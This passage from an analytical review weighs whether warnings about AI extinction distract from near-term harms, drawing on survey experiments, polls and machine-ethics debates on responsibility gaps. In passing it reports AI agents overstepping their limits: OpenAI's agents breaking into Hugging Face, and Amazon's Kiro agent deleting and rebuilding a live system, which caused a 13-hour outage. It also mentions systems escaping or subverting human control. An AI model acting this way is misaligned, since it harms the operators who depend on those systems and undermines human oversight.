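Even if all four effects were real, near-term governance would lose attention only if the attention AI could receive were limited. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, July 2023) that such a limit exists, because lawmakers, academics and funders all have limited capacity. They added that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, which concentrates attention further. Richards and colleagues compared extinction through AI with an asteroid strike, a real danger on which societies spend little because others are more pressing.

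This version of the argument does not depend on a hidden motive, and it suggests specific conflicts. A rule against releasing models openly, meant to stop an AI system from escaping human control, might obstruct rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. If researchers had to complete questionnaires about existential risk, they might spend less time asking whether their results were reproducible or their models biased. Richards and colleagues offered these as possibilities and did not document a case of either.

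They also wrote that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "The converse is not true." Limited attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour of parliamentary time spent on benefits software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction. They argued that a superintelligence would need people until machines ran the mines, factories and power stations, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards that automation. Teaching people to recognise manipulation by today's chatbots would also give them some protection against a more capable manipulator.

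Swoboda and colleagues answer a related argument, that curbing ordinary human carelessness and malice would leave little need to study an AI takeover. They reply that researchers may have to study takeovers to find out which human failings matter most, and that humanity might get only one chance to respond correctly. Existential-risk research can also help with present problems. Richards and colleagues themselves expected work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics, and on detecting manipulation, to be useful in the short term. In August 2023, an essay in Time argued that audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition, could one day catch a system subverting human control. The asymmetry is therefore much weaker than Richards and colleagues suggested, though their point about limited capacity still holds.

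Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction could occur. For example, someone worried about present harm might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this ineffective. But they judge the larger claim "largely unsupported", citing Grunewald's findings that search interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. Their verdict on the critics' evidence is fair, but it doesn't refute the critics' claim, because interest might have grown faster without the alarm about extinction.

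### When extinction outweighs everything else

Loi and colleagues object to expected-value reasoning more than to a shortage of attention. This method multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that ten trillion people might live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then count for as much as saving ten million lives, which is more than any audit of benefits software could achieve. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives cannot be balanced while one is "designed to override the other".

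They also object that the probabilities are personal judgements rather than observed frequencies, because they come from asking experts about something that has never happened. They add that forecasters may neglect dangers that are harder to model. For instance, human rights violations could weaken democracies until countries could no longer cooperate against a global threat.

If governments and funders followed this method strictly, they would always give present harms lower priority, which would crowd out near-term governance more completely than any newspaper could. But this criticism applies mainly to arguments that combine a tiny probability with an enormous future population. Many of the people who are most alarmed don't need to count future generations. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which amounts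 to more than 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

In *Big bang, low bar*, another reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price (2024) also counts people alive today among those at risk. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters fail. The seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests the risk should be no higher than in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights.

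By that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be almost certain that AI would not cause extinction before dismissing the warnings as fearmongering. Price argued that they could not have had the expertise to be so sure. He also rejected the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough disaster. His reason was that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

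Price makes a good case that somebody should be working on the risk, but his principle doesn't settle how much of the public debate the risk should take up. Preparing for it doesn't have to displace work on nearer problems. Part of *Nature*'s complaint was that doomsday talk was dominating the debate, and someone could agree with that while accepting everything Price says about *Challenger*. Price called the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

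### Who gains from the story

It is fairly easy to show that AI companies can gain from talk of superintelligence. O'Sullivan argues that the prospect of building humanity's last invention helps to justify very high valuations for companies with no consistent path to self-sufficiency. It is harder to show that the companies promote this talk for that reason, and harder still to show that it displaced action on present harms.

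Some critics infer from industry leaders' behaviour that their warnings about extinction are insincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. But continuing to build AI doesn't prove insincerity, because an executive might expect the danger to arrive several generations of AI later, or believe that a less careful rival would carry on regardless. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing to slow AI development, though Truthout reported that he worried this would fail unless China did the same.

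The motive for warning about superintelligence also does not determine whether the warning displaces attention to near-term governance. Richards and colleagues thought that most researchers who raised the alarm were sincere, but still expected them to distract politicians. A company might promote fear of superintelligence for purely commercial reasons and persuade nobody.

Companies also don't all benefit from the same argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". If a company's interest in an argument proved that the argument displaced attention from other issues, Clegg's remark would be equally good evidence that the distraction argument had diverted scrutiny from the most powerful models.

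Better evidence would connect a company's gain to a particular loss in near-term governance. For example, a committee might have abandoned an inquiry into benefits software after executives testified about extinction, or lobbying records might show that a company supported rules for hypothetical systems while opposing liability for the ones it already sold. Without such evidence, a commercial motive is a good reason to check someone's forecasts carefully, but it doesn't show what those forecasts displaced.

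### The reverse complaint

Some people think the crowding out happens in the other direction. In 2023 Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* reproduces part of an interview in which Whittaker responded. She found it stunning that anyone would say this about harms that were already happening and that historically marginalised groups felt most acutely.

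If Hinton's ranking is right, focusing on the less serious problem may take attention away from the more serious one. The online post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* calls the distraction argument itself a distraction from possible extinction, and points out that laws already cover current harms while few regulations deal with extinction-level threats. Supporters of a pause or a ban imply much the same when they ask governments to treat superintelligence as an emergency.

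The reverse complaint, that work on current harms crowds out work on extinction risk, requires the same kind of evidence as the original and has even less of it. A shortage of rules on extinction does not show that work on discrimination or privacy caused the shortage. Laws on current harms can also suggest more protection than people have, since a wrongly ranked claimant may be unable to use them.

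In the United States, the same people seem to have opposed both agendas. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Jodey Arrington told members of Congress who wanted to regulate AI to prefer "erring on the side of innovation". Representative Chip Roy said he did not want to regulate anything. Their objections, quoted in Truthout, would apply equally to auditing benefits software and banning superintelligence.

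### How much depends on the size of the risk

Grunewald came to doubt that the argument about distraction was worth having. In his view, sceptics reject existential risk because they think it is unreal, or that nobody can know whether it is real, and not because it lies in the future. People who concentrate on existential risk think a catastrophe could happen within years or decades and would kill everyone. He argued that the two camps would stop disagreeing about distraction if they could agree on how likely and how large the risks are.

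Newport (2026) argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. Anyone who believes this will find almost any public attention to the danger excessive. Also in 2026, Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti's call for an international treaty banning superintelligence, which argued that such fears could drown out sober deliberation. But the reply also called for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful AI systems, which many people who fear superintelligence want too.

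Agreement about probabilities would not end the whole dispute. Prospect's essay insists that the real objection is to how AI companies have framed the debate, not to the probabilities. Loi and colleagues reject the idea that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still disagree about whether a government may postpone a claimant's right of appeal to reduce that risk.

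Grunewald's point also bears only on whether a loss of attention was justified, not on whether it occurred. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree on whether alarm about it prevented the welfare office's audit. If it did, the claimants were worse off, even if the alarm was warranted.

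## Effects on public concern and news coverage

Researchers have tested part of the crowding-out claim by showing people headlines about extinction and then asking them about bias, misinformation and job losses. They found little evidence that fear of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. It is harder to tell whether talk of extinction pushes present harms out of the news.

### Three headline experiments

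*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the survey panel Prolific. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record in advance.

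Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. The headlines were about AI as a catastrophic risk for one group, AI's immediate harms for another, and its benefits for the third. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

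Participants then rated various threats from AI. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure they called *capability*. They later realised that this wording might mix up how probable a problem was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked about *likelihood*, the chance of each outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant the outcome would be if it happened. In June they asked about all three.

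Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June. Under the distraction argument, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms, but most of the estimated effects are small increases.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines (β) | Adjusted P |
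|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three or four would still pass the usual threshold by chance.

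Only the February increase in capability is clearly significant after the adjustment, and it is a spillover. But in May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. This is roughly what critics of superintelligence talk would expect. A reader who has just been thinking about extinction may still believe that software makes biased decisions, but find it less important.

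The June experiment did not repeat this result. The plausible range for the true effect in June, calculated from the unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. Each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while June participants rated every statement.

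The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. In June, participants rated the impact of existential risks, immediate risks and AI's benefits about the same. Human extinction would be more severe than a biased hiring decision, so participants probably weren't rating severity alone. It is therefore unclear what a fall of 0.42 points in May would mean.

Hoes and Gilardi reported no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, a weaker claim than their paper's title makes. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than that title and took the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

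### From five headlines to months of coverage

The experiments measured concern by asking participants directly about immediate harms, so even someone who had just read about extinction was prompted to think about biased software. People don't get that prompt in ordinary life. Months of news about superintelligence could reduce their attention to present harms without reducing their concern about them, as COVID-19 seems to have done for climate change.

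Another problem is that the control group read no headlines during the survey, but most of its members, like the other participants, had probably come across warnings about extinction by 2024. These had been in the news for at least eight months before the February experiment. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of reading five more headlines. If the first wave of coverage in 2023 had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

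Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes closer to politics. In February they recorded whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development, whether they signed one, and how important they considered other societal issues. In May they added support for AI governance and policies. The main text of their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the headlines changed what participants were willing to do. A participant could consider biased software just as serious as before but choose to sign a petition about extinction instead.

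*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

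Studies of longer exposure to the subject usually have fewer participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, was 70 per cent. People who attend such an event are not typical of the public, and the surveys covered only existential risk. Asking the same 89 people about discrimination or job losses would have been an easy way to test whether the event reduced their concern about those problems.

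### Searches and news stories

Grunewald looked for displacement in Google search data from January 2022 onwards. He assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and another topic, such as copyright. He then attributed any remaining connection between the two to the effect of existential risk on the other topic. This works only if nothing else affects both. A Senate hearing at which one witness discussed extinction and another discussed copyright would break the assumption, because it would increase searches for both without either causing the other.

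Grunewald estimated the effect of interest in existential risk on searches for fourteen topics, people and organisations. He measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for each topic usually vary. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with falls of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics. It was also associated with rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender. The estimates for the other ten were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

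Searches for copyright nevertheless rose by 1.3 standard deviations between the months after ChatGPT's launch and the period after extinction risk became prominent. If the model is right, they would have risen more without the alarm about extinction.

The two clear gains were for a critic and a campaigning organisation, while the two clear losses were for subjects, and this difference may also matter. Reporters often ask critics such as Bender to respond to warnings about extinction, so a reader who then searches for her name may be following that argument rather than learning about present harms. The same doubt applies to Grunewald's Twitter figures. They show that advocates of AI ethics gained followers at least as quickly during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it, and that Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had sudden jumps in followers.

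Grunewald admitted that the model probably left out other causes and called its results weak evidence. His own check suggests that it may also miss real effects. He tested whether interest in existential risk increased searches for people known for warning about it. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Time* article calling for AI development to be shut down was one of the events behind the alarm, the estimated increase was only 0.1 standard deviations. A model that barely detects this increase could easily miss a drop in attention to somebody else.

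More recent search data suggest a spillover in the opposite direction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tracks worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and barely responded to the British government's AI safety summit that November. They rose again in August 2025, during a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" that followed news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after staying near zero through all the earlier warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, but a present harm seems to have drawn attention to both extinction and regulation.

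Counting news stories would test the effect on coverage more directly. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about AI as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches existential-risk themes. But a study can find many alarmed stories about extinction without showing that they replaced other coverage.

The result of such a count can also depend on the coding rules researchers use to classify each story. An article might report a warning about extinction and spend its last third on biased hiring software. If coders must choose one main theme, they will probably choose extinction. Across a few hundred such articles, present harms would appear to be getting less coverage, even if newspapers were discussing them more than before. If coders can record several themes, the article counts towards both. Classifying stories by headline makes the problem worse, since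 few headlines have room for two dangers. Zhu's survey question, which asked for the single most important problem, had much the same flaw.

A useful content analysis would cover whole articles, allow several themes for each, and report both the number and the share of articles on each theme. It would also count different kinds of present harm separately, because a rise in stories about chatbots and teenagers could hide a fall in stories about AI in welfare offices.

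### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They want policies that reduce extinction risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to do badly.

The researchers wrote eighteen messages, three for each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages that they might rate highly if they saw each one alone.

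Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The average for mental health was low mostly because of one unsuccessful message about an AI therapist.

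A warning that motivates so few people is unlikely to draw many of them away from other causes, such as near-term governance, though it can still affect policy if ministers and funders take it seriously. The test did not measure displacement, which would have required showing some people the existential messages and comparing their response to messages about jobs with that of people who had not seen them. It also measured only relative appeal, so it cannot show whether even the messages about jobs would have persuaded anyone to write a letter. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

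The low score for extinction may reassure people who work on wrongful decisions, but the low score for inequality should matter more to them, and it is worrying. Inequality was probably the theme closest to cases like a family losing its benefits because of a faulty ranking. If such cases compete with other concerns for public sympathy, those concerns may well be workers' fear of redundancy or parents' fear of chatbots.

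In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. About 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. The messages and the survey predate the alarm of autumn 2026, so extinction might score better now.

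### Polls before and after September 2026

Opinion polls span the months of real news coverage that the experiments could not reproduce, but comparable polls are hard to find. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys on AI capture a single point in time, and that two recurring surveys by the polling company YouGov are among the few sources that show change over time.

Wording alone can produce very different poll results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking the risk is high, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern had fallen.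 Earlier in the year, a YouGov survey asked a third question, which didn't mention AI, and found 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned Americans are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). That November, the figure was 43 per cent. It was 36 per cent in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*) and back at 43 per cent by June 2025 (YouGov 2025). A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that asking people how concerned they are probably biases their answers. This is a better reason to distrust the levels than the changes, because the wording stayed the same.

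YouGov has also asked workers whether they are concerned about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. The latest figure is from YouGov (2026), a poll that also covered salary cuts.

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Workers concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| July 2023 | – | 35% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | – | 35% |
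| August 2024 | – | 34% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 35% |
| March–April 2026 | – | 36% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points and then regained most of that, while workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, but it also doesn't show much spillover from one concern to the other. People may judge the risk to their own jobs mainly from what they see at work.

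Concern about other present harms rose along with concern about extinction. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned about extinction rose by six points, and the share *very* concerned about deepfakes (misleading AI-made video and audio) rose from 58 to 63 per cent. The shares very concerned about dependency on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact rose by five points each. These are small changes for samples of about 1,100. In each survey, the same people answered all the questions, so a June sample that happened to include more pessimists would have raised every figure.

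Public concern about AI was already rising before the alarm of September 2026, which makes it harder to compare concern before and after that month. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center in August, reported that Americans had become more worried over the years and that concern among young adults was still climbing. If concern about present harms is higher in October than in spring, the earlier trend could explain the increase even if attention to superintelligence had no effect.

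The clearest change around September was among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but was 44 per cent for conservatives. Displacement should therefore be easiest to find among liberals. If fear of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, liberals should now care less about those harms than they did before, or at least less than they would have otherwise.

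The ABC poll offers rough evidence that worry about extinction doesn't crowd out concern about near-term risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that the pollsters asked about several risks in the same way. More Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) and increasing economic inequality (54 per cent) than saw a high risk of extinction. The groups most worried about extinction were also the most worried about inequality.

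| | High risk of human extinction | High risk of greater economic inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 66% |
| Independents | 34% | 57% |
| Republicans | 24% | 36% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken between 16 and 18 September. Most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and a larger majority worried about people using the models to harm others. Concern about jobs remained widespread, and people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

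Neither poll shows that one worry caused another, because Democrats may have been more worried about inequality before the alarm about superintelligence began. To tell whether that alarm changed their concern about present harms, a pollster would need to have asked them the same questions about inequality, hacking and jobs in the spring.

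## Machine ethics and the assignment of responsibility

Critics of machine ethics suspect that interest in how well a machine chose makes people forget those who designed, bought and supervised it. Suppose a program at a welfare office ranks a claim too low and a family wrongly loses its benefit. A newspaper could ask whether the program treated the family fairly, or who bought the program and why no official caught the mistake. The two articles might leave readers equally worried about AI in welfare offices, so a survey of their worries would not pick up the difference.

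The blog post *Ethical AI* describes how this could happen when an institution buys software. Its staff ask the vendor whether the product is "ethical" and stop asking who audited the training data, who would be liable for discrimination or what an injured person could do about it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can hold itself to moral principles. Someone who confuses the two meanings may accept "autonomous behaviour" as a full explanation of a failure and never ask who decided what the system was allowed to do.

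Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that today's AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them, and that treating them as moral agents leads to "misplaced responsibility". In her view, fears of catastrophe from future superintelligence eclipse this more mundane danger.

These writers describe a mechanism but do not measure it. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* cites evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots plainly are not. The critics also need to show that blaming a program reduces the blame placed on the minister who bought it, since people can blame both.

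### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Some philosophers think people can be overlooked for a better reason, which is that none of them is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer hands over control of a product by telling the buyer how it will behave. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

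Machines that learn make it harder to hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what they do. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adjusts its own program in response to traffic patterns to reduce waiting times. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator's program had changed since it left the factory, and the building's staff had not instructed it to do this. Matthias calls cases like this a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be justly held responsible for them. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they are not simply product flaws.

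But the manufacturer did control the decision to sell an elevator that experiments on its passengers, and it could have set a maximum waiting time. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is probably the main issue for near-term governance, because a law can impose duties on those who sell or install a machine even when nobody can foresee what it will do on a given day.

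There are also several kinds of responsibility, and one can be missing while others are present. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes five responsibility gaps, any of which the welfare office could have.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
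| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm in public | No official can say why the claim ranked low |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Nobody was careless |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | The family bears the loss |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent harm | Nobody has to check refusals |
| Virtue | Someone who tries to take responsibility | Staff regard errors as the program's business |

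A government could close some of these gaps and leave others open. Compulsory insurance, for example, would pay the family even if nobody deserved blame, so Matthias's argument that it is harder to find a culprit is no reason to deny them compensation.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different problem, in which the wrong person gets the blame. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

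One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left in the reactor. Misled by another reading, operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. It came out later that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

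Rules can also create a crumple zone. Elish describes certification standards under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 had met that standard when the plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, so under the standard only the crew could have malfunctioned. Yet decades of research had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly from an automatic system.

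Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers correctly blamed a computer error. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem to be most at risk of blame in the days after a dramatic accident, before anyone has investigated its causes.

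Elish's cases complicate the charge against machine ethics. In a crumple zone, people regard the machine as sound and blame the nearest human, which is almost the reverse of treating the machine as a wrongdoer. Designers and managers can escape attention either way. Nobody in 1979 was debating whether a reactor's control system could be a moral agent, so managers can evidently escape attention even without machine ethics.

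Medsker and Virmani find a crumple zone in a recent software failure. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, asked to fix a defect, deleted a live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that Amazon blamed an engineer for something no human could have prevented. This goes too far, since they argue elsewhere that a person chose those permissions. They make a better point about approval rules: Amazon required two people to approve such a change by an engineer but had never extended the rule to agents. That oversight decision was probably not the engineer's responsibility.

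### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Many machine ethicists want to build *artificial moral agents*, machines that can make moral judgements without a person's help at the time. Formosa and Ryan, who support the idea, use a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor to explain which machines are in dispute. The lowest level covers any machine that can have moral effects, such as a kettle that can burn someone. The second covers machines that act morally without representing moral principles, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit moral agent would represent moral principles and apply them to new situations, and a full moral agent would also have consciousness and free will. The dispute is mostly about explicit moral agents, because reliable cash machines are uncontroversial and conscious machines do not appear imminent.

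van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, thought the field had never properly justified the attempt. They were worried partly about attention and money, noting that funders such as Elon Musk supported the work and that the media took a keen interest in it. They went through the reasons that machine ethicists had given and rejected each of them.

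Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. It advises the operator, who still decides what to do.

Another reason given for building moral machines is that they would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding guards and sensors or by restricting where people may use them, and that nobody has proposed giving a lawnmower moral reasoning. If the aim is to prevent injury, they say, designers should call the result a safe robot, because calling it moral encourages users to believe that it cares about them. They also find it inconsistent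 to argue both that robots need morality because their behaviour is unpredictable and that morality will make the public trust them.

They are also sceptical that machines could reason better than people about right and wrong, because there is no agreed standard for judging the machines' answers. They argue that a machine that refused immoral orders could itself do harm, as when a woman who has had a few drinks tries to drive away from a violent partner and her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They conclude that governments should suspend the commercial sale of robots that supposedly reason ethically.

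Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they think safety is not enough for every machine. They describe three situations in which a machine may need moral judgement and cannot wait for a person to supply it:

- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would.
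- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine.

Formosa and Ryan hold that a responsibility gap is a practical problem for regulation or convention to solve. A law could make manufacturers or owners responsible for driverless cars, much as dog owners are already responsible for dogs they don't fully control. They admit that a shared insurance scheme would leave some people dissatisfied, because victims often want to see a particular person punished.

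The two sides disagree about whether to build such machines but largely agree that people should answer for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right to object to calling machines moral, since a vendor would gain from describing its product that way. But a machine with explicit principles could make responsibility easier to assign. If the welfare office's program contained a written rule that urgent need counts twice as much as a month of waiting, an inspector could read the rule and ask who approved it. A program that had learned its priorities from old case files would contain no such rule. Matthias similarly contrasted older AI systems, whose rules people could inspect and correct, with neural networks, which people can judge only by their behaviour.

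Danaher questions the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that responsibility gaps are bad. He focuses on *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors short of ventilators had to decide which patients would get one. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the distress. All three have drawbacks. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine can sometimes have smaller drawbacks, because no person has to bear the burden of it, and that people can get this benefit only if they accept that some responsibility gaps are worth having.

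He says only "sometimes", and the ventilator case suits his argument because a doctor on the ward could not have produced another ventilator. The welfare office is a harder case. If its program has to choose between two families because ministers cut the budget, sparing the official a painful decision may also let the ministers avoid hard questions about the cut. Delegation is easier to defend when nobody chose the shortage, or when someone still has to answer for it.

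### Driverless cars

The most famous questions in machine ethics concern a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million answers through a website that showed visitors pairs of possible crashes and asked which the car should choose. The scenarios varied in nine ways, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The website combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected visitors' answers.

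Participants from 233 countries and territories most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The car was 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere.

These results show what visitors to a website preferred, and most of those who described themselves were young men with a college education. The scenarios also left no uncertainty about who was in the road or who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged both limits, and they did not recommend that manufacturers simply follow the majority.

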